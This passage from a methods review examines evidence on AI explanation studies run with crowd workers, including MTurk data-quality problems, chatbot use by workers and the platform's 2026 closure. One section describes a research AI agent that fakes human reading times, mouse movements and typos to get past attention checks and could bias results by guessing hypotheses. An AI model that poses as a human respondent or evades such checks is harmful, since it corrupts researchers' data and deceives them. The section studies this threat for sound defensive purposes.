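Outside an experiment, people can stop using an AI they dislike. Buçinca and colleagues accept that trust and preference may predict whether people will pay attention to an AI and follow its recommendations. An AI that helps less in the laboratory can therefore help more in practice if people use it more often. Suppose people get 60% of decisions right alone, 75% with one AI that gives explanations and 70% with another. If they consult the first for 40% of their decisions, they get 66% right overall. If they consult the second for 90%, they get 69% right.

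This defence needs evidence that ratings predict use, and most of these experiments couldn't provide it because workers couldn't choose whether to see the AI's advice. The exception was Ray and colleagues' first experiment, in which players gave up points to see explanations and did so more often as they went on. But the helpfulness ratings come from the second experiment, where players couldn't choose whether to see explanations, so nobody can compare the ratings with what players were willing to give up.

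Performance on an experimental task is also an imperfect standard. Researchers choose how often the AI is wrong, and this can decide which explanation comes out ahead. In the food experiment, workers got 3 percentage points more answers right with rules when the AI was right, and 15 points more with examples when it was wrong. If both differences are real, examples are better overall only when the AI's accuracy *p* satisfies

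15(1 − *p*) > 3*p*,

which means when *p* is below about 83%. The AI in the experiment was right 75% of the time, so examples led by between one and two points. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, rules would lead by about two points, and workers' ratings would have picked the better explanation. The three-point difference was not significant, so this is only an illustration. It also assumes that people would treat a more accurate AI in the same way. But a researcher who calls ratings misleading has to say how accurate the AI will be in use, and how much worse it is to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one.

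Finally, some studies may have failed to find a link between ratings and behavior because their data were noisy. Unreliable ratings or measures of performance weaken correlations. Each worker in the food experiment met only three AI mistakes with each kind of explanation, far too few to show which workers were good at catching them. Comparisons between types of explanation have a similar problem, because most of these studies tested only two to four types. With two types, the one with higher ratings would also lead to better decisions half the time by chance.

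Testing whether ratings can identify better explanations would take a study with dozens of explanation designs instead of two to four. One group of workers would rate each design, and another group, assigned at random, would use it to make decisions.

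## Checks on who was answering, and the closure of Mechanical Turk

Every comparison of explanations depends on workers reading them. Requesters on MTurk knew little about the person behind a worker ID beyond an approval rate and a self-declared country. From 2018 onwards, several groups of researchers tested how far they could trust these workers.

### Masked locations and the scare of 2018

On 7 August 2018, a researcher asked a Facebook group for psychologists whether anyone else had noticed more bad data from MTurk. Other researchers had also seen nonsensical answers, many from the same map coordinates, and suspected bots. TurkPrime (2018), a company that sold recruiting tools for the platform, traces the scare to the Facebook post.

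Most of the suspect respondents were probably people rather than bots. The Association for Psychological Science's *These Aren't the Bots You're Looking For* describes TurkPrime's investigation. The respondents passed tasks designed to catch bots, but they often failed an English test and questions about American culture. When TurkPrime showed them a picture of an eggplant, a little over half called it a "brinjal", the Indian English word for it. They had reached surveys meant for Americans by connecting through rented servers that hid their location.

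A group of political scientists then checked the IP addresses of nearly 25,000 people who had taken their MTurk surveys since 2013. Every survey had required respondents to be in the United States and have an approval rate of at least 95%. In the summer and autumn of 2018, about 20% of respondents were abroad or connected through a server that hid their location. The share had already passed 15% in April 2015, well before the scare.

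In a new survey of 576 people that August, the same researchers flagged 96 (16.7%) for their IP addresses. They also included five simple checks, such as asking for a year of birth at the start and an age at the end. Of the unflagged respondents, 2.8% failed at least one check, compared with 24% of those with masked addresses and 32% of those whose addresses showed they were abroad. An address is a useful warning sign, but most of the flagged people passed all five checks.

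### The same survey on five panels

For *Data quality in online human-subjects research*, Douglas, Ewell and Brauer (2023) gave the same survey to about 500 people from each of five sources: MTurk, Prolific, CloudResearch (TurkPrime's later name), the survey company Qualtrics, and their own university's students. They counted respondents as high-quality only if they passed at least four of five attention checks and met six other conditions, such as taking at least three minutes and having a unique map location.

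| | MTurk | CloudResearch | Prolific | Qualtrics | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-quality respondents | 26% | 62% | 68% | 53% | 53% |
| Cost of each one | $4.36 | $2.00 | $1.90 | $8.17 | $0 |
| Remembered which video they had seen | 52% | 82% | 83% | 75% | 73% |
| Correlation between answers to a repeated question | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.69 |

The 26% partly reflects a strict definition. It required a unique map location, which only 53% of the MTurk workers had, and software that converts IP addresses to locations is imprecise enough to place two honest workers at the same spot. The definition also excluded workers who admitted that their own data were poor, which penalises honesty.

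The result on the video question is harder to explain away. Respondents watched a 75-second video and later picked its description from three options, so a third of those who remembered nothing would have guessed correctly. If a share *x* remembered the video and 52% answered correctly, then *x* + (1 − *x*)/3 = 0.52, so *x* is about 28%. The same calculation gives 75% for Prolific.

The CloudResearch respondents were also MTurk workers. The company let researchers recruit from the same marketplace but admitted only workers on its approved list and blocked suspicious locations. So MTurk still had many careful workers in 2023, but researchers who used only Amazon's filters had trouble reaching them.

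### People who talk a lot and rarely talk

In *Why you shouldn't trust data collected on MTurk*, Kay (2025) asked people how strongly they agreed with each statement in 27 pairs of opposites, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". People who agree with one statement should disagree with the other, so the two answers should be negatively correlated.

In 2024, Kay recruited 100 people on Prolific, 100 on Connect (CloudResearch's own panel), 400 on MTurk with no quality filter, and 600 on MTurk who had completed more than 500 tasks with approval rates above 95%. The table shows how many pairs were significantly correlated in each direction.

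| Sample | Negative, as expected | Positive |
|---|---|---|
| Connect | 21 of 27 | 0 |
| Prolific | 23 of 27 | 0 |
| MTurk, no filter | 0 | 26 of 27 |
| MTurk, no filter, after excluding careless workers | 0 | 18 of 27 |
| MTurk, experienced workers | 0 | 26 of 27 |
| MTurk, experienced workers, after excluding careless ones | 1 of 27 | 7 of 27 |

For two opposite statements about talking, the correlation was −0.56 on Connect and +0.46 on unfiltered MTurk. Random answers alone would have moved the correlation towards zero without making it positive. Kay's explanation is that careless people rarely answer at random. They choose the same option repeatedly, or alternate between "agree" and "strongly agree", so they give a statement and its opposite similar scores.

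When Kay looked at individual workers, 48% of the unfiltered ones and 43% of the experienced ones tended to answer opposite statements in the same direction, compared with 1% on Connect and none on Prolific. Those shares are high, but the result doesn't mean that 96% of workers were careless. Many may have answered honestly, but the others' answers outweighed theirs.

Kay concludes that researchers cannot trust data from MTurk at all. His samples are good evidence for 2024 but weak evidence for 2018 to 2021, when researchers published many of the explanation studies described here. Some of those studies contain their own evidence that workers were paying attention, which a study that collects only ratings cannot provide. In the beer-review experiment by Bansal and colleagues, unassisted workers got 82% of two-option questions right. If 30% of them had been guessing, the rest would have needed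 to get 96% right. In the study of damaged reasoning by Park and colleagues, 69% of workers reported an error when the reasoning contained a contradiction and 15.5% when it was intact. Workers who ignored what they read would have reported errors equally often in both groups, so at least 53% must have responded to the content.

### What bad answers do to an explanation study

Suppose careful workers rate their trust in an AI at 4.0 when it explains itself and 3.5 when it doesn't, and that 30% of the workers in each group pay no attention. Those workers may choose a number from 1 to 5 at random, which averages 3, or always choose 5.

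| | With explanations | Without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is careful | 4.00 | 3.50 | 0.50 |
| 30% answer at random | 3.70 | 3.35 | 0.35 |
| 30% always answer 5 | 4.30 | 3.95 | 0.35 |

If a share *q* of workers in both groups is inattentive, the general rule is

observed difference = (1 − *q*) × difference among careful workers + *q* × difference among the others.

The last term is zero when inattentive workers give the same answers whatever they see. The measured difference is then the true difference multiplied by 1 − *q*, here 0.7. Habitual agreement shrinks the measured difference as much as random answering does, but it also raises every average, so a mediocre explanation can score above 4 out of 5.

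Random answers shrink the difference between groups and spread the ratings out, so a study needs more workers to detect it. If careful workers' ratings have a standard deviation of 1 and 30% of workers answer at random, the number needed per group for 80% power rises from 63 to about 184.

This rule works on real data from the political scientists' survey of 576 people. In the survey's experiment with nine treatments, respondents with suspicious addresses reacted to differences between the treatments only 0.28 times as strongly as the others. Since they made up a sixth of the sample, the rule predicts that effects in the full sample should be 0.83 + 0.17 × 0.28 = 0.88 times as large as among valid respondents, which is close to the actual figure of 0.87.

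Correlations can go wrong in a more serious way, because habitual agreement can create a relationship that doesn't exist. Suppose that careful workers' ratings of helpfulness and trust are unrelated, with an average of 3 and a variance of 1. Another 30% alternate between 4 and 5 on both questions, which gives them an average of 4.5 and a variance of 0.25. Over the whole sample,

covariance = 0.7 × 0.3 × (4.5 − 3)² = 0.47

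variance = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.47 = 1.25,

so the correlation is 0.47 / 1.25, or 0.38. A researcher would report that workers trust an AI more when they find its explanations helpful, when all the data show is that some people like the right-hand side of the scale. If the careful workers' correlation were −0.5, as it should be for opposite statements, the same 30% would turn it into +0.10.

Adding pairs of opposite questions to a trust survey is an easy way to detect habitual agreement. If every question is worded in the same direction, habitual agreement is harder to detect because it looks like high internal consistency.

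### Removing workers after assignment

If researchers exclude workers as careless because of what they did after being assigned to a condition, the explanations themselves can affect who gets excluded.

Excluding workers who answer too quickly can make explanations look harmful when they have no effect. For example, two groups of 100 workers might judge reviews, one with explanations and one without. In each group, 60 careful workers get 80% of the reviews right and 40 hurried workers get 60%. The explanations make no difference to anyone's accuracy, so both groups average 72%. The researcher then removes everyone who spent less than five seconds per review. Without explanations, all 40 hurried workers are removed, and the average rises to 80%. With explanations, there is more on the screen, so 20 of the hurried workers take slightly longer than five seconds and stay in. That group's average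 is (60 × 80 + 20 × 60) / 80, or 75%, which is five points lower.

This is the same problem as selective dropout, except that the researcher causes it. A comprehension question about the explanation is worse, since only the group that saw the explanation can fail it. Similar numbers of exclusions in each group are reassuring but not conclusive, because the rule may remove different kinds of people from each group.

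Researchers can avoid the bias by excluding people only for something that happened before they were assigned to a condition, such as a masked IP address or a failed practice round. If they also want to exclude workers for later behaviour, they can write down the rule in advance and report the results both with and without those workers. Crowd workers are so easy to exclude that researchers may be tempted to keep tightening the rule until the result looks right.

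### Which filters worked

Filtering workers by approval rate did little to keep out careless ones. In Kay's study, the experienced workers failed the three attention measures more often than the unfiltered ones (61% compared with 47%). A likely reason, given in *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation*, is that academics usually have to pay everyone who finishes a study, whatever the quality of the answers, so a careless worker can keep a nearly perfect approval rate. *Assessing the quality and reliability of the Amazon Mechanical Turk* (2025) reports that workers with approval rates of 95% or more missed many attention checks and tended to give the same answer repeatedly. It recommends "Master" workers, a group that Amazon selected for good performance, for studies that need neither large samples nor people new to research.

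Simple attention checks were too easy. In the survey by Douglas and colleagues, 94% of MTurk workers chose "strongly agree" when told to, and 98% could multiply three by four, but only about half picked the right video. In the political scientists' second survey, of 1,440 people, removing everyone who failed either of two attention checks reduced the share with suspicious addresses only from 27% to 17%. It also removed 41% of the people whose addresses were not suspicious.

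Blocking suspicious addresses at the start worked better. In an October 2018 trial, the same researchers turned away 85 of 406 people and told them how to appeal. Nobody appealed, although one person complained that they were an American abroad. Blocking stops people who lie about where they are, but it doesn't stop Americans who answer carelessly.

Comprehension and practice tests can resemble the real task, which is an advantage, but they also narrow the sample. Bansal and colleagues used them before assignment, and their workers' high accuracy suggests that the tests helped. However, because the screening for the law school questions was strict, those results describe people who are good at such questions.

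Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022), in *A Needle in a Haystack*, took qualification rounds further to find workers who would agree with one another when judging summaries of articles. They started with 200 people who had more than 1,000 approved HITs and approval rates of at least 99%. In the first round, workers learned six criteria, applied them to three summaries, and had to match the researchers' judgments almost perfectly. Of the 200, 26 passed and 62 failed the attention check. The second round was ten longer HITs, about an hour's work, and 12 people finished it. The search cost $514, or about $43 for each worker found.

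The 12 then received a new task, rating how much of one summary's information also appeared in another. Eight completed it, and their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.53, compared with 0.08 for 276 ordinary workers. Removing the ratings of ordinary workers who had read too fast or done fewer than three HITs barely changed the 0.08, so screening workers beforehand improved agreement far more than filtering them afterwards.

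Workers who agree with each other can still be wrong. On a sample of 50 questions, the selected workers' scores had a correlation of only 0.03 with experts' scores. The 95% interval runs from −0.61 to 0.65, so the result doesn't establish whether the workers matched the experts. When workers rate helpfulness, selecting them for agreement may also hide the fact that an explanation helps some users and not others.

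Cuskley and Sulik (2024), in *The Burden for High-Quality Online Data Collection Lies With Researchers*, object to blaming the platform. They argue that good online data always takes considerable labour and expertise, and that MTurk seemed cheap only to researchers who overlooked this. Zhang and colleagues' success partly supports this argument, but a researcher who needs 100 people per group can hardly recruit them from a pool in which 6% pass.

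### Workers who used a language model

A careful-looking answer may also come from a chatbot. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid MTurk workers $1 to summarise a medical paper's abstract in about 100 words. They collected 46 different summaries from 44 workers around 1 June 2023, six months after ChatGPT appeared.

To detect AI-written summaries, the researchers trained a classifier on summaries people had written for the same task before chatbots like ChatGPT existed, and on summaries ChatGPT wrote from the workers' instructions. The classifier was right on 99% of texts it had not seen. It labelled 21 of the 46 new summaries (46%) as synthetic when the probability threshold was 50%, and 15 (33%) when it was 98%. The well-known range of 33% to 46% therefore reflects the choice of threshold. The sampling error is larger because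 there were so few summaries, and the two 95% intervals together stretch from 20% to 61%.

The researchers also recorded keystrokes and pasting. Workers typed five summaries entirely in the box, and the classifier labeled all five human. Of the 13 pasted summaries that shared little text with the original abstract, it labeled 10 synthetic, which suggests that workers had copied them from somewhere else.

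Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, repeated the task on Prolific that July and estimated that about a third of 168 summaries were synthetic. In a second experiment with 720 people, the estimate was 28% when the researchers did nothing to discourage AI use, and 16% when they directly asked people not to use it and also showed the abstract as an image, which prevented copying. Asking people afterwards is unreliable. Of 31 people who had almost certainly used a language model, for example because they pasted text from ChatGPT's web page, only 11 admitted it.

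These figures are weak evidence about rating scales. Summarising a medical abstract is tedious for a person and easy for a chatbot, but asking a chatbot which number to click takes longer than clicking "4". The detection method wouldn't work on ratings either, because a 4 from a person looks the same as a 4 from a machine. News reports have also overgeneralised the result. TechSpot's *Amazon is shutting down Mechanical Turk after more than 20 years* (2026) gives 46% as the share of workers who used AI for the platform's tasks, without mentioning that the figure came from 46 summaries.

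In an explanation study, chatbot use is more of a risk for the written comments in which workers say why they trusted an answer, and for the decisions themselves when the questions are hard and easy to copy. If a worker in the group without AI pastes a logic question into a chatbot, that worker has AI help, which lowers the measured benefit of the study's own AI. This is a new problem for anyone repeating experiments that were run before ChatGPT.

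### AI agents that take whole surveys

An AI agent can complete a study without any person reading it. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built one around o4-mini, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken. The program gives the model an invented age, income, education and home state, records its earlier answers, and imitates human reading times, mouse movements and typing errors. The agent failed 10 of 6,000 attention checks. When a question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first digits of pi, it typed 17 every time.

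The agent also gave coherent answers on rating scales, so it can create a false effect, whereas careless workers usually dilute a real one. When Westwood asked it to guess the purpose of an experiment about public support for military strikes, it was right in about 85% of trials in one condition and 96% in the other. In an explanation study, an agent could easily infer that the researcher expects more trust when the AI explains itself. If 10% of each group were agents that rated explained answers one point higher, an explanation with no effect on people's trust would appear to raise it by 0.1 points.

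Whether agents actually do this is a separate question. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, point out that completing a survey from a link is much easier than joining a panel, building a history and getting past its identity checks. They also criticise Westwood for withholding his code. One of the five works for Prolific and another used to advise it, and both interests are relevant to the argument.

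*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, the largest count so far, also has a link to Prolific. It covers 5,200 respondents, 400 in each of 13 samples from ten platforms. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), the researchers flagged fewer than 1% of responses in 12 of the samples and about 16% on MTurk. The MTurk responses were inconsistent and showed little comprehension, whereas real AI agents outperformed people on nearly every measure of quality, so the researchers suspect old-fashioned scripts that click through surveys.

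Prolific paid for the study and built the detector. Westwood objects that nobody outside the company can test it. In a trial, the detector correctly identified all 125 surveys completed by AI and all 124 completed by people. No false alarms in 124 cases is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 2.4%, so the few flags on other platforms might all be mistakes, but the 16% on MTurk could not all be. The detector's record with five known AI systems is also weak evidence that it would catch an agent built to evade it. A second preprint, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, reports large differences between seven platforms.

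Careless people remain a more common problem than AI agents. Kay asked participants whether they were a large language model. In the unfiltered MTurk sample, 37% said yes and another 27% answered "English". An agent like Westwood's would have said no, so these answers look more like those of people who agreed out of habit or misread the question.

### Workers in place of doctors

Crowd workers who pass checks for honesty and attention may still be the wrong people to ask, because many explanation systems are meant for doctors, judges or loan officers.

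The difference matters most when an explanation works by letting people check the AI. Suppose an AI reports pneumonia and highlights part of a chest X-ray. A radiologist may see that the highlighted shadow is a rib and reject the diagnosis. A crowd worker can judge only whether the highlight looks neat and convincing. The same explanation could reduce over-reliance among radiologists and increase it among crowd workers. In a study by Nourani and colleagues, for example, novices often missed the AI's mistakes in labelling insects.

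The direct test would be to give the same explanations to doctors and to crowd workers, and none of the studies described here did that. Zhang and colleagues came closest by comparing workers with experts on summaries, but their results were too imprecise to settle even that comparison. Khanna and colleagues' medical students responded to explanations much as Bansal and colleagues' crowd workers did, which gives some indirect support for using lay people. So the direction of an effect may carry over to people with training, but its size and the balance between benefit and harm may not.

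Crowd workers are a reasonable choice when the intended users are the general public, as with hotel reviews or search results. They can also show whether people understand a chart or notice a warning, if understanding it takes no special knowledge. For a medical system, it is sensible to use crowd workers to discard confusing designs and then test the remaining ones on doctors.

Zhang and colleagues also tried language models as raters. GPT-4's scores had a correlation of 0.83 with the experts' scores, compared with 0.03 for the workers' scores. This makes a model a plausible substitute for people who check what a summary contains, but not for the people an explanation is supposed to help, because a study of over-reliance needs participants who can be misled as those people can.

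### The closure

In July 2026, Wheatley (2026) reported in *Amazon's Mechanical Turk service now on life support* that Mechanical Turk would accept no new customers from 30 July, though existing ones could continue to use it. News broke on 25 August that it would close altogether on 30 September. Kauffman, who had worked on the platform and helped to organise its workers, writes that only a fraction of users saw the banner announcing the closure, and that most of the workers she encountered heard about it from one another. Amazon's email followed on 27 August. In the notice on the Mechanical Turk website, Amazon gave no reason beyond an "assessment" of its services.

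Researchers had been leaving MTurk for years. Many of the more recent experiments described earlier used Prolific, and Connect is another common choice. Both require higher pay. Kay gives the minimum as $8.00 an hour on Prolific and $6.50 on Connect, while a requester on MTurk could offer one cent per assignment. Because so many MTurk responses were unusable, the real difference in cost was smaller than these rates suggest, and Douglas and colleagues paid less than half as much for each good respondent on Prolific as on MTurk. Other rivals that TechSpot names, such as Scale AI and Mercor, recruit people mainly to help train AI models.

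Prolific's chief executive, Bradley, lists identity checks, more than 50 screening checks and, since February 2026, a test for non-human behaviour that runs throughout a study. These are the company's claims about its own product, and moving to Prolific does not fully solve the problem. Oconnel (2025) applied strict standards to both platforms and found that 10% of 354 MTurk participants and 43% of 345 Prolific participants provided high-quality data. NORC's *Fraudulent respondents and bots in nonprobability surveys* (2026) estimates fraud across the market research industry at 15% to 30%.

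### Repeating the old experiments

Researchers can no longer rerun an old MTurk study on the platform to measure how much the pool of workers contributed to its result. Even before the closure, a rerun would not have used quite the same pool, since the workers who answered in 2024 were evidently different people from those who answered a decade earlier, or behaved differently.

The study materials are easier to save. Many studies ran on web pages outside MTurk, so researchers can send participants from another platform to the same screens. Researchers who kept IP addresses can also recheck old data for workers who masked their locations.

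A new result may differ from the old one even if people respond to explanations as before. In the earlier example, the difference was 0.35 points in an MTurk sample with 30% random answers, but it would be 0.45 in a panel with 10%. The mix of people also changes. In the samples collected by Douglas and colleagues, 36% of MTurk workers were women, compared with 68% on Prolific.

A researcher who has improved an explanation should therefore test both versions and the control group on Prolific, with random assignment, rather than compare new Prolific ratings with old ones from MTurk. If the original effect then fails to appear, the cause could still be chance, the new participants or an error in the first study. Running the experiment on two current platforms would at least show how much the result depends on where the participants come from.
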